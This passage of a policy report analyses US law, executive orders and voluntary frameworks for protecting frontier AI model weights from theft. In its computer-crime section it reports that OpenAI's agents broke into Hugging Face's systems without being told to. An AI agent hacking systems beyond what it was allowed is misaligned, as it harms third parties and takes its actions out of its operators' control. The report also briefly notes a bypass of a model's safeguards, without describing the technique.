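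A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal. Anthropic used its lead with Mythos to let software companies fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. A thief who took the weights in the first week would have removed much of that advantage. Developers may also have models they never release, such as the internal "Model 2" that The Next Web says Anthropic has no plans to sell. The lead over free models could also grow if Chinese developers stop publishing their weights or can't get enough chips. Free models also don't reduce the value of customer data, access keys or unpublished ideas.

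The objection is stronger against spending heavily to protect older models. A company could apply its strictest controls to its newest models and relax those controls for each model once free alternatives match it, provided the old weights don't reveal ideas the company still uses.

Open-weight competition also makes egress limits more useful, because they only have to delay a thief until an open-weight model is as good as the one being stolen. In the earlier example, a daily limit combined with checks on the model's answers extended the theft of a compressed model to 288 days. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind, the thief could download an equally good one before finishing the theft.

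## Which federal laws and standards already apply?

Federal law punishes people who steal from AI companies but has few rules about how well those companies must protect themselves. The most detailed security rules apply to government agencies, and some also apply to private developers through contracts, mainly with the Defense Department. An AI company that sells nothing to the government is mostly subject to general laws that Congress wrote with other businesses in mind.

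| Who is bound | Main rules | Effect on an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal agencies | The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA); sections 1512 and 6601 of the 2026 defence act | None directly |
| Defence contractors | NIST's SP 800-171, through contract terms; section 1513, once it reaches contracts | Meet the security terms or risk losing the contract |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on cyber incidents | Tell investors about serious attacks |
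| Everyone | Computer-crime, trade-secret and consumer-protection law | Legal weapons against thieves; a ban on misleading or unfairly harming customers |
| Nobody | NIST's AI overlays and Cyber AI Profile; the 2015 information-sharing law | Advice, and legal protection for sharing warnings |

### The defence act and military suppliers

The newest rules written for AI are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual military policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to "develop and implement a Department of Defense-wide policy" for the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address seven threats, whether or not the attacker works for a state. They include harmful code in model files, supply-chain attacks and "model extraction", which means using a model's answers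 to copy it.

Section 1512 governs the department's own systems, so it would affect a developer only if the department copied parts of the policy into its contracts. The policy was due 180 days after enactment, on June 16, 2026, and a report to the two armed services committees was due on August 31. The section doesn't require the department to publish either document, and it is unclear whether the department has delivered them.

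*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more to AI companies because it applies to contractors. It requires a framework of physical and cyber security practices. The secretary must then change the purchasing rules, or take similar action, "to require covered entities to implement the best practices". Covered entities are any organisations, including cloud companies, with an agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

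The protected material includes source code, training data, testing software, details of methods, and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but it appears in section 1513 of the statute.) The framework gives priority to the systems of most interest to "cyber threat actors", a phrase broad enough to include criminals. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive military and intelligence computers.

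On paper, this is probably the closest federal law comes to requiring a developer to protect its model weights from a criminal gang, but it applies only to AI that the department acquires. It doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for internal use, even if it is the company's most dangerous. A supplier such as Mercor would be directly covered only if it had its own agreement with the department.

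It is also unclear how far the duty extends when the department buys access to a model that the public uses too. Guarding only the government's copy would achieve little if others were easier to steal. The definition includes components used throughout a system's development and deployment, which suggests that the duty covers the other copies. However, the section calls for requirements "narrowly tailored" to what each contractor does.

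Congress gave the Pentagon considerable discretion to be lenient with contractors. The secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, cites a Pentagon strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Kraus still sees cybersecurity as one area where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree.

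Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the new contract terms. It required only a progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026, and it is unclear whether the department sent one. Contractors have no new duty under the section until the purchasing rules change.

Many defence contractors already have to follow SP 800-171, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme checks whether they do. Section 1513 directs the department to build on that programme. But the weights of an ordinary commercial model usually don't count as the sensitive government information that SP 800-171 protects, however valuable they are.

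### Does section 6601 leave out criminals?

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also directs the NSA's AI security centre to write guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain and development process that would be most useful to an adversary, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The NSA may work with companies on the guidance and provide computing resources, but companies do not have to take part or follow the advice.

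The operative text contains the term "nation-state" five times and refers to "adversaries" alone only once, in a passage about weak points that would let adversaries compromise AI systems. That passage concerns only weak points that would have this effect "if accessed by nation-state adversaries". Even if Congress deliberately made the passage broader, as a lawyer could argue, at most it might cover a gang that exploits something a state has already broken into. The required guidance therefore leaves out independent gangs, hobbyists and employees acting for themselves.

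The section doesn't stop the NSA from covering non-state attackers. Much of the advice on states would apply to them too, since the defences RAND recommends against states include all those it recommends against gangs. The omission matters more for smaller companies. Guidance on stopping the strongest attackers may recommend hardware and isolation that a start-up can't afford, without explaining which cheaper steps would stop a criminal. The NSA may also classify the guidance and choose who receives it, so a supplier like LiteLLM might never see it.

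Section 6601 sets no deadline either. Of the NSA's 2026 publications, the September advisory on distillation comes closest to what Congress asked for, because it explains how to stop companies in a rival state from copying American models. But it isn't a general guide to protecting weights from theft, and it is unclear whether the NSA has issued such a guide in classified form.

### The fiscal 2027 defence act

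As of December 8, 2026, Congress had not passed the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee released the final 4,110-page text that day (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The House wanted to pass it separately, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other bills, including one to keep the government funded. The House had approved its own earlier version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

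Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would set up a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management" of AI systems. Tools of this kind search an organisation's computers for sensitive data and check who can access it. They could find forgotten copies of model weights, but a pilot programme doesn't require developers to look for them.

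Two proposals in earlier drafts could matter more, though the December text may have changed or dropped them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI security centre would share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. The committee's summary doesn't limit the sharing to threats from states, so the pilot could partly fill the gap in section 6601. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

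### NIST's catalogue and its AI versions

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, which are measures such as logging access or training staff. FISMA requires federal agencies to choose controls from it according to how much harm a breach would do. An AI company that sells cloud services to agencies usually applies these controls through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for such services. Other companies can choose whether to use the catalogue.

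The catalogue describes controls in general terms because it has to suit everything from a payroll system to a satellite. NIST is therefore writing overlays, which select the controls that matter for one kind of system and explain how to apply them. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed five for AI. Four are for organisations that use AI, with one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents and multiple agents working together. The fifth, for AI developers, is the most relevant to protecting weights. NIST began with the predictive AI overlay and released an outline of it for discussion in January 2026.

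The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed. It adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results an organisation should aim for, such as knowing what equipment it has and being able to recover from an attack. The profile's three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026. Both the overlays and the profile were still drafts in early 2026.

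Control AC-6, "least privilege", shows how an entry in the catalogue can end up as a setting on a developer's computers.

| Stage | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Catalogue (SP 800-53) | Users and programs get only the access they need for their assigned tasks |
| Federal baseline | Agencies must apply the control to systems where a breach would do moderate or severe harm |
| Related enhancements | Someone reviews access rights regularly, and the system records the use of special powers |
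| NIST's 2024 guidance for AI developers | The same principle limits direct access to the weights of closed models |
| A developer's own settings | A researcher can run a model without being able to read its weights file; a contractor's key works only for the model that the contractor is testing |

According to Anthropic, the last of these settings would have prevented the Mythos incident. But under AC-6, the company decides who needs access. A developer could give 500 people permission to copy the weights, record a reason for each person, and claim to comply. RAND's SL3 is stricter, and in its example only 20 people can copy the weights.

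### When is stealing from an AI company a computer crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to deliberately access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also covers deliberately damaging a computer with malicious code, selling passwords, and threatening to release stolen data unless the victim pays. A first offence of stealing information can bring up to five years in prison if the thief acted for financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. Deliberate damage can bring up to ten years. Victims who meet certain conditions, such as losing at least $5,000 within a year, can also sue.

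The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers outside attackers well. Congress had in mind conduct like TeamPCP's alleged malware attacks and logging in with somebody else's password. The Act covers insiders poorly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by entering files or databases that are off limits to them, so opening permitted files for a bad reason doesn't count.

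An engineer who is allowed to read the weights and copies them to sell has therefore probably not broken this part of the CFAA. If the company lets the engineer run the model but blocks access to the weights file, getting around that block would probably be a crime, so limiting access also gives prosecutors a stronger case.

Current law is hard to apply to AI companies whose own agents break into other systems. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody at the company told them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that present law wouldn't support a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thought a company could no longer plead ignorance after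 several such incidents. Bailey's view seems safer for now, because knowing that agents sometimes hack isn't the same as knowing about a particular break-in. A criminal who sends an agent to attack a chosen target doesn't have this defence.

### What does trade-secret law cover?

Trade-secret law fills much of the gap that *Van Buren* left for insiders, because it can apply even to someone who had permission to open the file, depending on what they took and why. Stealing a trade secret for someone's economic benefit carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 15 years if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, with both offences.

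A company that steals a secret can face a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If a rival stole a model that had cost $200 million to train and a court counted the whole amount, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets the owner sue in federal court. A judge can order the thief to stop using the secret and, in extraordinary circumstances, have officers seize the copies before the thief knows about the case. Seizure could work against an employee who still has the only stolen copy, but not against a gang that has copied the weights to servers abroad. If the weights appear on public websites, the thief is still liable, but the weights are effectively no longer secret.

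To qualify for trade secret protection, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". This is the nearest thing in general federal law to a security standard for weights and research ideas, and a company that fails to meet it can be denied a remedy. Courts look for ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who can see the material, so a company could easily meet the requirement while falling well short of SL3. The rule also doesn't help members of the public harmed by a stolen model, since only the secret's owner can bring the civil claim.

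An employee is immune from liability under trade-secret law for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. This immunity would not cover posting model weights online as a protest.

| Conduct | Hacking law (CFAA) | Trade-secret law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gang breaks in and copies the weights | Strong case | Strong case |
| An employee copies files they may open | Probably no case | Strong case if the owner protected them |
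| Strangers run a restricted model with someone else's login | Probably a case | Weak unless they take something secret |
| A customer distils a model through ordinary accounts | Weak case | Weak case |

Both laws work mainly by deterrence, so they do little against overseas gangs that expect never to face an American court.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against the developer as well as the thief. Its founding statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. The agency has for years used this power against companies with poor data security, and a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham.

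Leaked chat histories would fit this approach well, since the customers whose conversations became public would be the injured consumers. The approach would be harder to apply to stolen weights. A criminal might use them to hurt people who had never dealt with the developer, and the FTC would have to show that this injury was likely and that the developer's poor security was to blame.

Deception may be easier to prove. If a company promised customers that it protected its models from criminals and knew that it didn't, the FTC could argue that the promise misled them, but would have to show that it mattered to their decisions. A developer that promises nothing avoids this risk, so the rule can penalize a company for being open about its security.

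The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to improve and seek fines if the company disobeys, but the order has to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order's requirement for reasonable security was too vague to enforce.

The agency's current investigation could show how far it intends to take these powers. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The subpoenas let the FTC see unpublished company records, which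 might include evidence about the companies' security, but they don't establish that either company broke the law.

### Who has to report an attack?

No general federal rule requires an AI company to report the theft of its model weights. Whether the company has to tell anyone depends on who owns it, what it sells and what the thief took.

Under a 2023 SEC rule, a company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. The rule covers Alphabet and Meta but not privately held developers. Even a covered company may not have to disclose a dangerous theft. The theft of a flagship model would probably be material to a company that sells little else, but Alphabet might decide that the theft of a smaller model with dangerous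 abilities had no real effect on its finances.

Defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report an incident that affects the sensitive government information they hold. This rule might not cover an attack that reached only a commercial model, for the same reason that SP 800-171 does not cover the model.

A broader reporting duty may come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The proposal would cover many larger companies in 16 critical sectors. These include information technology but not AI, so the biggest developers would probably have to report. Start-ups such as LiteLLM might not, although an attack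 on one can reach thousands of other organisations.

These reports would go to the government, not the public. They would still help in cases like TeamPCP's campaign, where hardly anyone admitted being hit, because CISA could connect several victims' reports and warn others without naming the victims.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn each other and the government about attacks. It is often called "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share, including claims that competitors broke antitrust law by cooperating. For example, LiteLLM's customers could share the web address that received the stolen passwords so that others could block it.

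The Congressional Research Service's April paper gives January 30, 2026, as the expiry date, but Congress has since brought the law back. A stopgap funding bill in September extended it to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, so it was in force on December 8. A House bill introduced that day would extend it, along with government funding, to March 19, 2027, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

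Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want protection until 2035. The Trump administration also supports a renewal of several years. The prospects may improve in 2027, when Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to replace Paul as chair of the responsible committee.

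The repeated lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If so, the uncertainty could affect young AI suppliers more than big technology companies with established arrangements.

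The law's scope may matter as much to AI developers as its expiration date. Daniel thought that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation. The statute excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" from its definition of a cybersecurity threat. Distillation through stolen accounts involves more than such a violation, so companies could probably share details of it. But if a distiller paid for its accounts and broke only the terms of use, the law might not protect rival developers from antitrust claims if they compared their records.

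## What does the federal voluntary framework for frontier models do?

The framework lets developers show a powerful new model to the government before releasing it and agree with officials on who else may use it early. It does little to stop anyone from stealing the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes protection from theft a policy goal but sets no security standard for developers' own computers. A national-security memo three days later offers more practical help, but only to companies that want it.

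### What the order contains

The White House's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and deals mainly with AI models that are good at hacking.

| Section | What it does | Value to a developer worried about theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | States the policy, including protection of intellectual property from theft | None by itself |
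| 2(a)–(c) | Gives priority to the cyber defence of federal computers | Safer agencies, some of which may hold models |
| 2(d) | Sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Faster fixes for software that developers also use |
| 3(a) | Creates a secret test to decide which models are "covered" | None directly |
| 3(b) | Sets up early access for the government and trusted partners | Security conditions on the government's access |
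| 3(c) | Rules out reading section 3 as permission for mandatory licensing | None |
| 4 | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack | Some deterrence, if the thief uses AI |

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of essential services. Its members are to coordinate their scans for software flaws so they don't interfere with each other, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. AI developers would benefit because they run much of the same software as everyone else. But the clearinghouse would have done little for LiteLLM or Mercor, whose attackers relied on stolen or forgotten credentials. The clearinghouse's list of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to attackers, and the order sets no specific rules for protecting it.

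Under section 3(a), the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the order even if it could help extremists make a biological weapon.

Section 3(b) lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as a review before public release, but the release to partners may come earlier. The developer and the government then choose the partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

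Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases of identity fraud, wire fraud and computer crime in which the attacker used AI to break in, whatever the target. A gang that sent an AI agent into a developer's network would be a priority, but an employee who copied a model's weights onto a portable drive would not. The section doesn't name the trade-secret statutes, which best fit theft by an employee, and its general reference to other criminal laws covers only people who use AI in an attack.

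### Does the order protect models from theft?

The order's policy statement promises to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section gives instructions for protecting developers' systems. The order doesn't define "adversaries", though the word usually means foreign governments in national-security documents.

Section 3(b) comes closest to a security rule. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements apply only to that access, and they seem intended to protect the developer from a leak by the government. A company could meet all of them while keeping another copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

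Two passages might support a broader reading. The policy statement also includes a promise to harden private companies' systems against "external threats", and section 2(c) directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools. A large AI company might qualify, because the government classifies information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. But the order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and operators don't have to accept the tools.

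The unpublished framework might contain more requirements than the order does. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees' access would be limited. The article doesn't make clear whether this means the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting government employees' access would simply carry out section 3(b), but limiting access for the developer's employees would require participants to adopt something like RAND's SL3 controls for a month. Even then, the weights could be stolen before the review began or after it ended.

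On the published text, then, the order leaves developers to decide how well they protect their own models.

### The unpublished terms

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through the framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director on August 4. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House didn't announce any agreements afterwards, so attendance doesn't prove that a company takes part in the framework.

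Public information about the terms comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. This scope may be broader than the order's test of hacking ability. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. The framework would probably exclude companies with less advanced models.

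The framework also exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption makes sense if theft is the only concern, since nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. But it also means the review would not cover the models that criminals can most easily use to attack AI companies.

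According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the White House still hadn't published the framework in mid-October. Five Democratic senators had asked for the criteria in the summer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the framework secret. Criminals could use a list of trusted partners to learn which organisations have a restricted model, and the test questions would be useless if developers could train on them. The case for keeping the security conditions secret is much weaker. If they were published, a start-up that supplies the big developers could copy good rules for storing models and logging access.

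In a separate agreement in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. If the audits cover protection against theft, they could improve security more than the framework does, though the commitment is also voluntary.

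### Testing by CAISI and the NSA

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, was examining unreleased models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with NIST in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Under the newer agreements, companies provide model versions with some or all safeguards removed, because refusals prevent testers from measuring a model's full abilities.

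CAISI can't restrict a model, no matter what it finds. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It still recommends that CAISI lead evaluation, because a standards body working under public agreements is more open than an intelligence agency.

The NSA appears to be taking the lead instead. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name them. If he is right,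 the framework is less voluntary in practice than on paper.

The published purpose of this testing is to find out what a model can do, and none of it is known to check whether the developer could prevent the model's theft. The results could still help a company decide which weights to guard most carefully, because a model's abilities affect how much damage its theft would cause. VandeHei notes that the labs still "secure and police themselves".

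### Help against foreign spies

The June 5 memo, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Section 4(c), the part that matters most to developers, gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI.

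Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting models and data centres from foreign adversaries. That is a fair account of the memo's overall concern, but section 4(c) contains no such limit, unlike section 6601 of the defence act, which repeatedly names nation-states. The wording of section 4(c) would therefore let agencies use the partnerships against criminals too.

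In practice, federal agencies seem to be concentrating on foreign spies. On December 8 the NSA announced that it was working with AI labs because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement followed VandeHei's report that the administration had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research that might help break widely used encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down but didn't say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

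This research shows why officials worry about states more than gangs. VandeHei reported that the labs hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A government might be able to supply that power, while a typical gang could only sell the idea to someone who can.

The memo lists several kinds of help that companies might receive. Their value against non-state attackers varies a good deal.

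| Help in section 4(c) | Likely value against non-state attackers |
| --- | --- |
| Vetting of personnel | High for planted job candidates; lower for employees who turn dishonest later |
| Joint red-team exercises (practice attacks) | High, because they reveal weaknesses that any attacker could use |
| Physical and cyber security for data centres | High against burglars and gangs |
| Threat intelligence | Good for gangs abroad; little for hobbyists and insiders at home |
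| Research that companies can't do alone | Moderate; much of it would probably serve SL4 and SL5 |
| Technical support like that for defence suppliers | Depends on whether it covers ordinary systems as well as the weights |

Section 4(c) does not exclude suppliers like LiteLLM or Mercor, but an intelligence agency is more likely to approach five famous labs than hundreds of start-ups. The agency would also be poorly placed to watch an American employee who plans to sell model weights to a rival, since monitoring such a person is the FBI's job.

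The memo also requires a strategy that includes baseline AI security practices. These practices, like the policy in section 1512 of the defence act, would apply to a developer only through a contract.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a separate, binding power to require a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement, sent to Anthropic in a letter, covered the company's own foreign employees. Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

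Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complained that it gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It considered the technique narrow and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

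The administration said that Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to the Atlantic Council. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic in an open letter. Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell whether the danger justified the order.

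The controls ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he kept the right to change at any time. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

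The directive's legal basis was unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of remote software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

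Section 3(c) of the order didn't prevent any of this. It limits only how section 3 may be interpreted, not the powers that other laws provide. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created mandatory licensing by order without statutory authority. But the threat of another letter may be enough to make companies comply. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that on June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, while objecting to such a process as a long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

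The government restricted who could use the models but did not publicly require Anthropic to protect the weights better against theft. Of Anthropic's three commitments, the one on security risks comes closest to addressing this, but its published description is too vague to show whether it covers theft. The controls were also poorly suited to non-state attackers. The licence rule covered loyal foreign engineers at Anthropic but not criminals with American passports, who lost access only because Anthropic shut everyone out.

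The episode may also make companies less open with the government. The Atlantic Council warns that they may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement. Likewise, a developer that finds an intruder near its model weights will hesitate to report the break-in to the government if reporting it might cost three weeks of sales.

### Does sharing create more places to steal from?

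Every organisation that receives a model becomes another target for thieves, but the danger depends on whether the organisation gets a login, which the developer can cancel, or its own copy of the weights. The order uses the word "access", which could mean either. Axios reported that the models would be "stored" in high-security environments, which suggests copies but might only describe how companies would host the models.

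A single badly managed contractor can be enough to let outsiders use a model, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April showed. The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. In early June, Anthropic was extending its Mythos programme from about 50 organisations to around 200, with the new members in more than 15 countries, according to Government Executive. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly chance of at least one such failure would rise from about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) to 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

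A few agencies are less likely to leak copies of the weights than 200 companies are to leak logins, but a leak of the weights would be permanent. Classified networks are hard for gangs to reach, so insiders are probably the greater danger there. The NSA has lost valuable secrets before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, one of which helped the WannaCry ransomware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers. Civilian agencies are easier targets, and CISA has already reported many AI-assisted attacks on government systems.

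The June memo could increase the number of these copies because it calls for agencies to exchange models across separate secure networks. It also calls for contracts that bar companies from disabling AI systems the military depends on. This would weaken one of the main protections against misuse, the developer's ability to switch a model off. An intruder who gained control of such a system could keep using it until the government noticed.

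CAISI's tests carry a related risk because the models tested may have no safeguards. A criminal would find such a model more useful than the commercial version, even without obtaining its weights.

Sharing also has security benefits. Testers may find a weakness before criminals do, and trusted partners can use a model to fix their own systems before attackers have one as capable. Neither benefit requires the developer to hand over the weights. The safest arrangement would be for the developer to keep the weights and give each tester a login that expires after the 30 days and works only for one model and from approved machines. Officials' preference for nearly finished models also reduces the risk, because fewer versions circulate. A test on a classified network may still require a copy, and the developer then has to trust security arrangements that it may not be allowed to inspect.

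## Should federal security requirements be mandatory?

There is a good case for a short list of binding security rules for the largest AI developers, if an independent party checks compliance. In other American industries, voluntary rules and self-certification have often left basic security gaps. But mandates also have a mixed record. Several AI proposals before Congress deal with testing models rather than securing them, and none of the main bills would directly cover the small suppliers through which criminals have reached AI companies.

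### Why companies might spend too little

A company deciding how much to spend on security counts its own losses from a theft but has less reason to count the harm to everyone else. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and the public $4 billion, and a measure costing $30 million a year would make a theft two percentage points less likely each year. The measure would save the company an average of $20 million a year, so it isn't worth buying for the company alone. Including the public's losses, the average saving would be $100 million a year.

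Competition makes this worse. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that companies racing to build better models may see security as something that slows them down, especially if they believe their rivals aren't investing in it. Anthropic's policy fits this argument, since it recommends stronger security for the whole industry but doesn't commit to adopting it alone. A binding rule would remove the disadvantage of investing in security relative to American rivals, but not relative to foreign ones.

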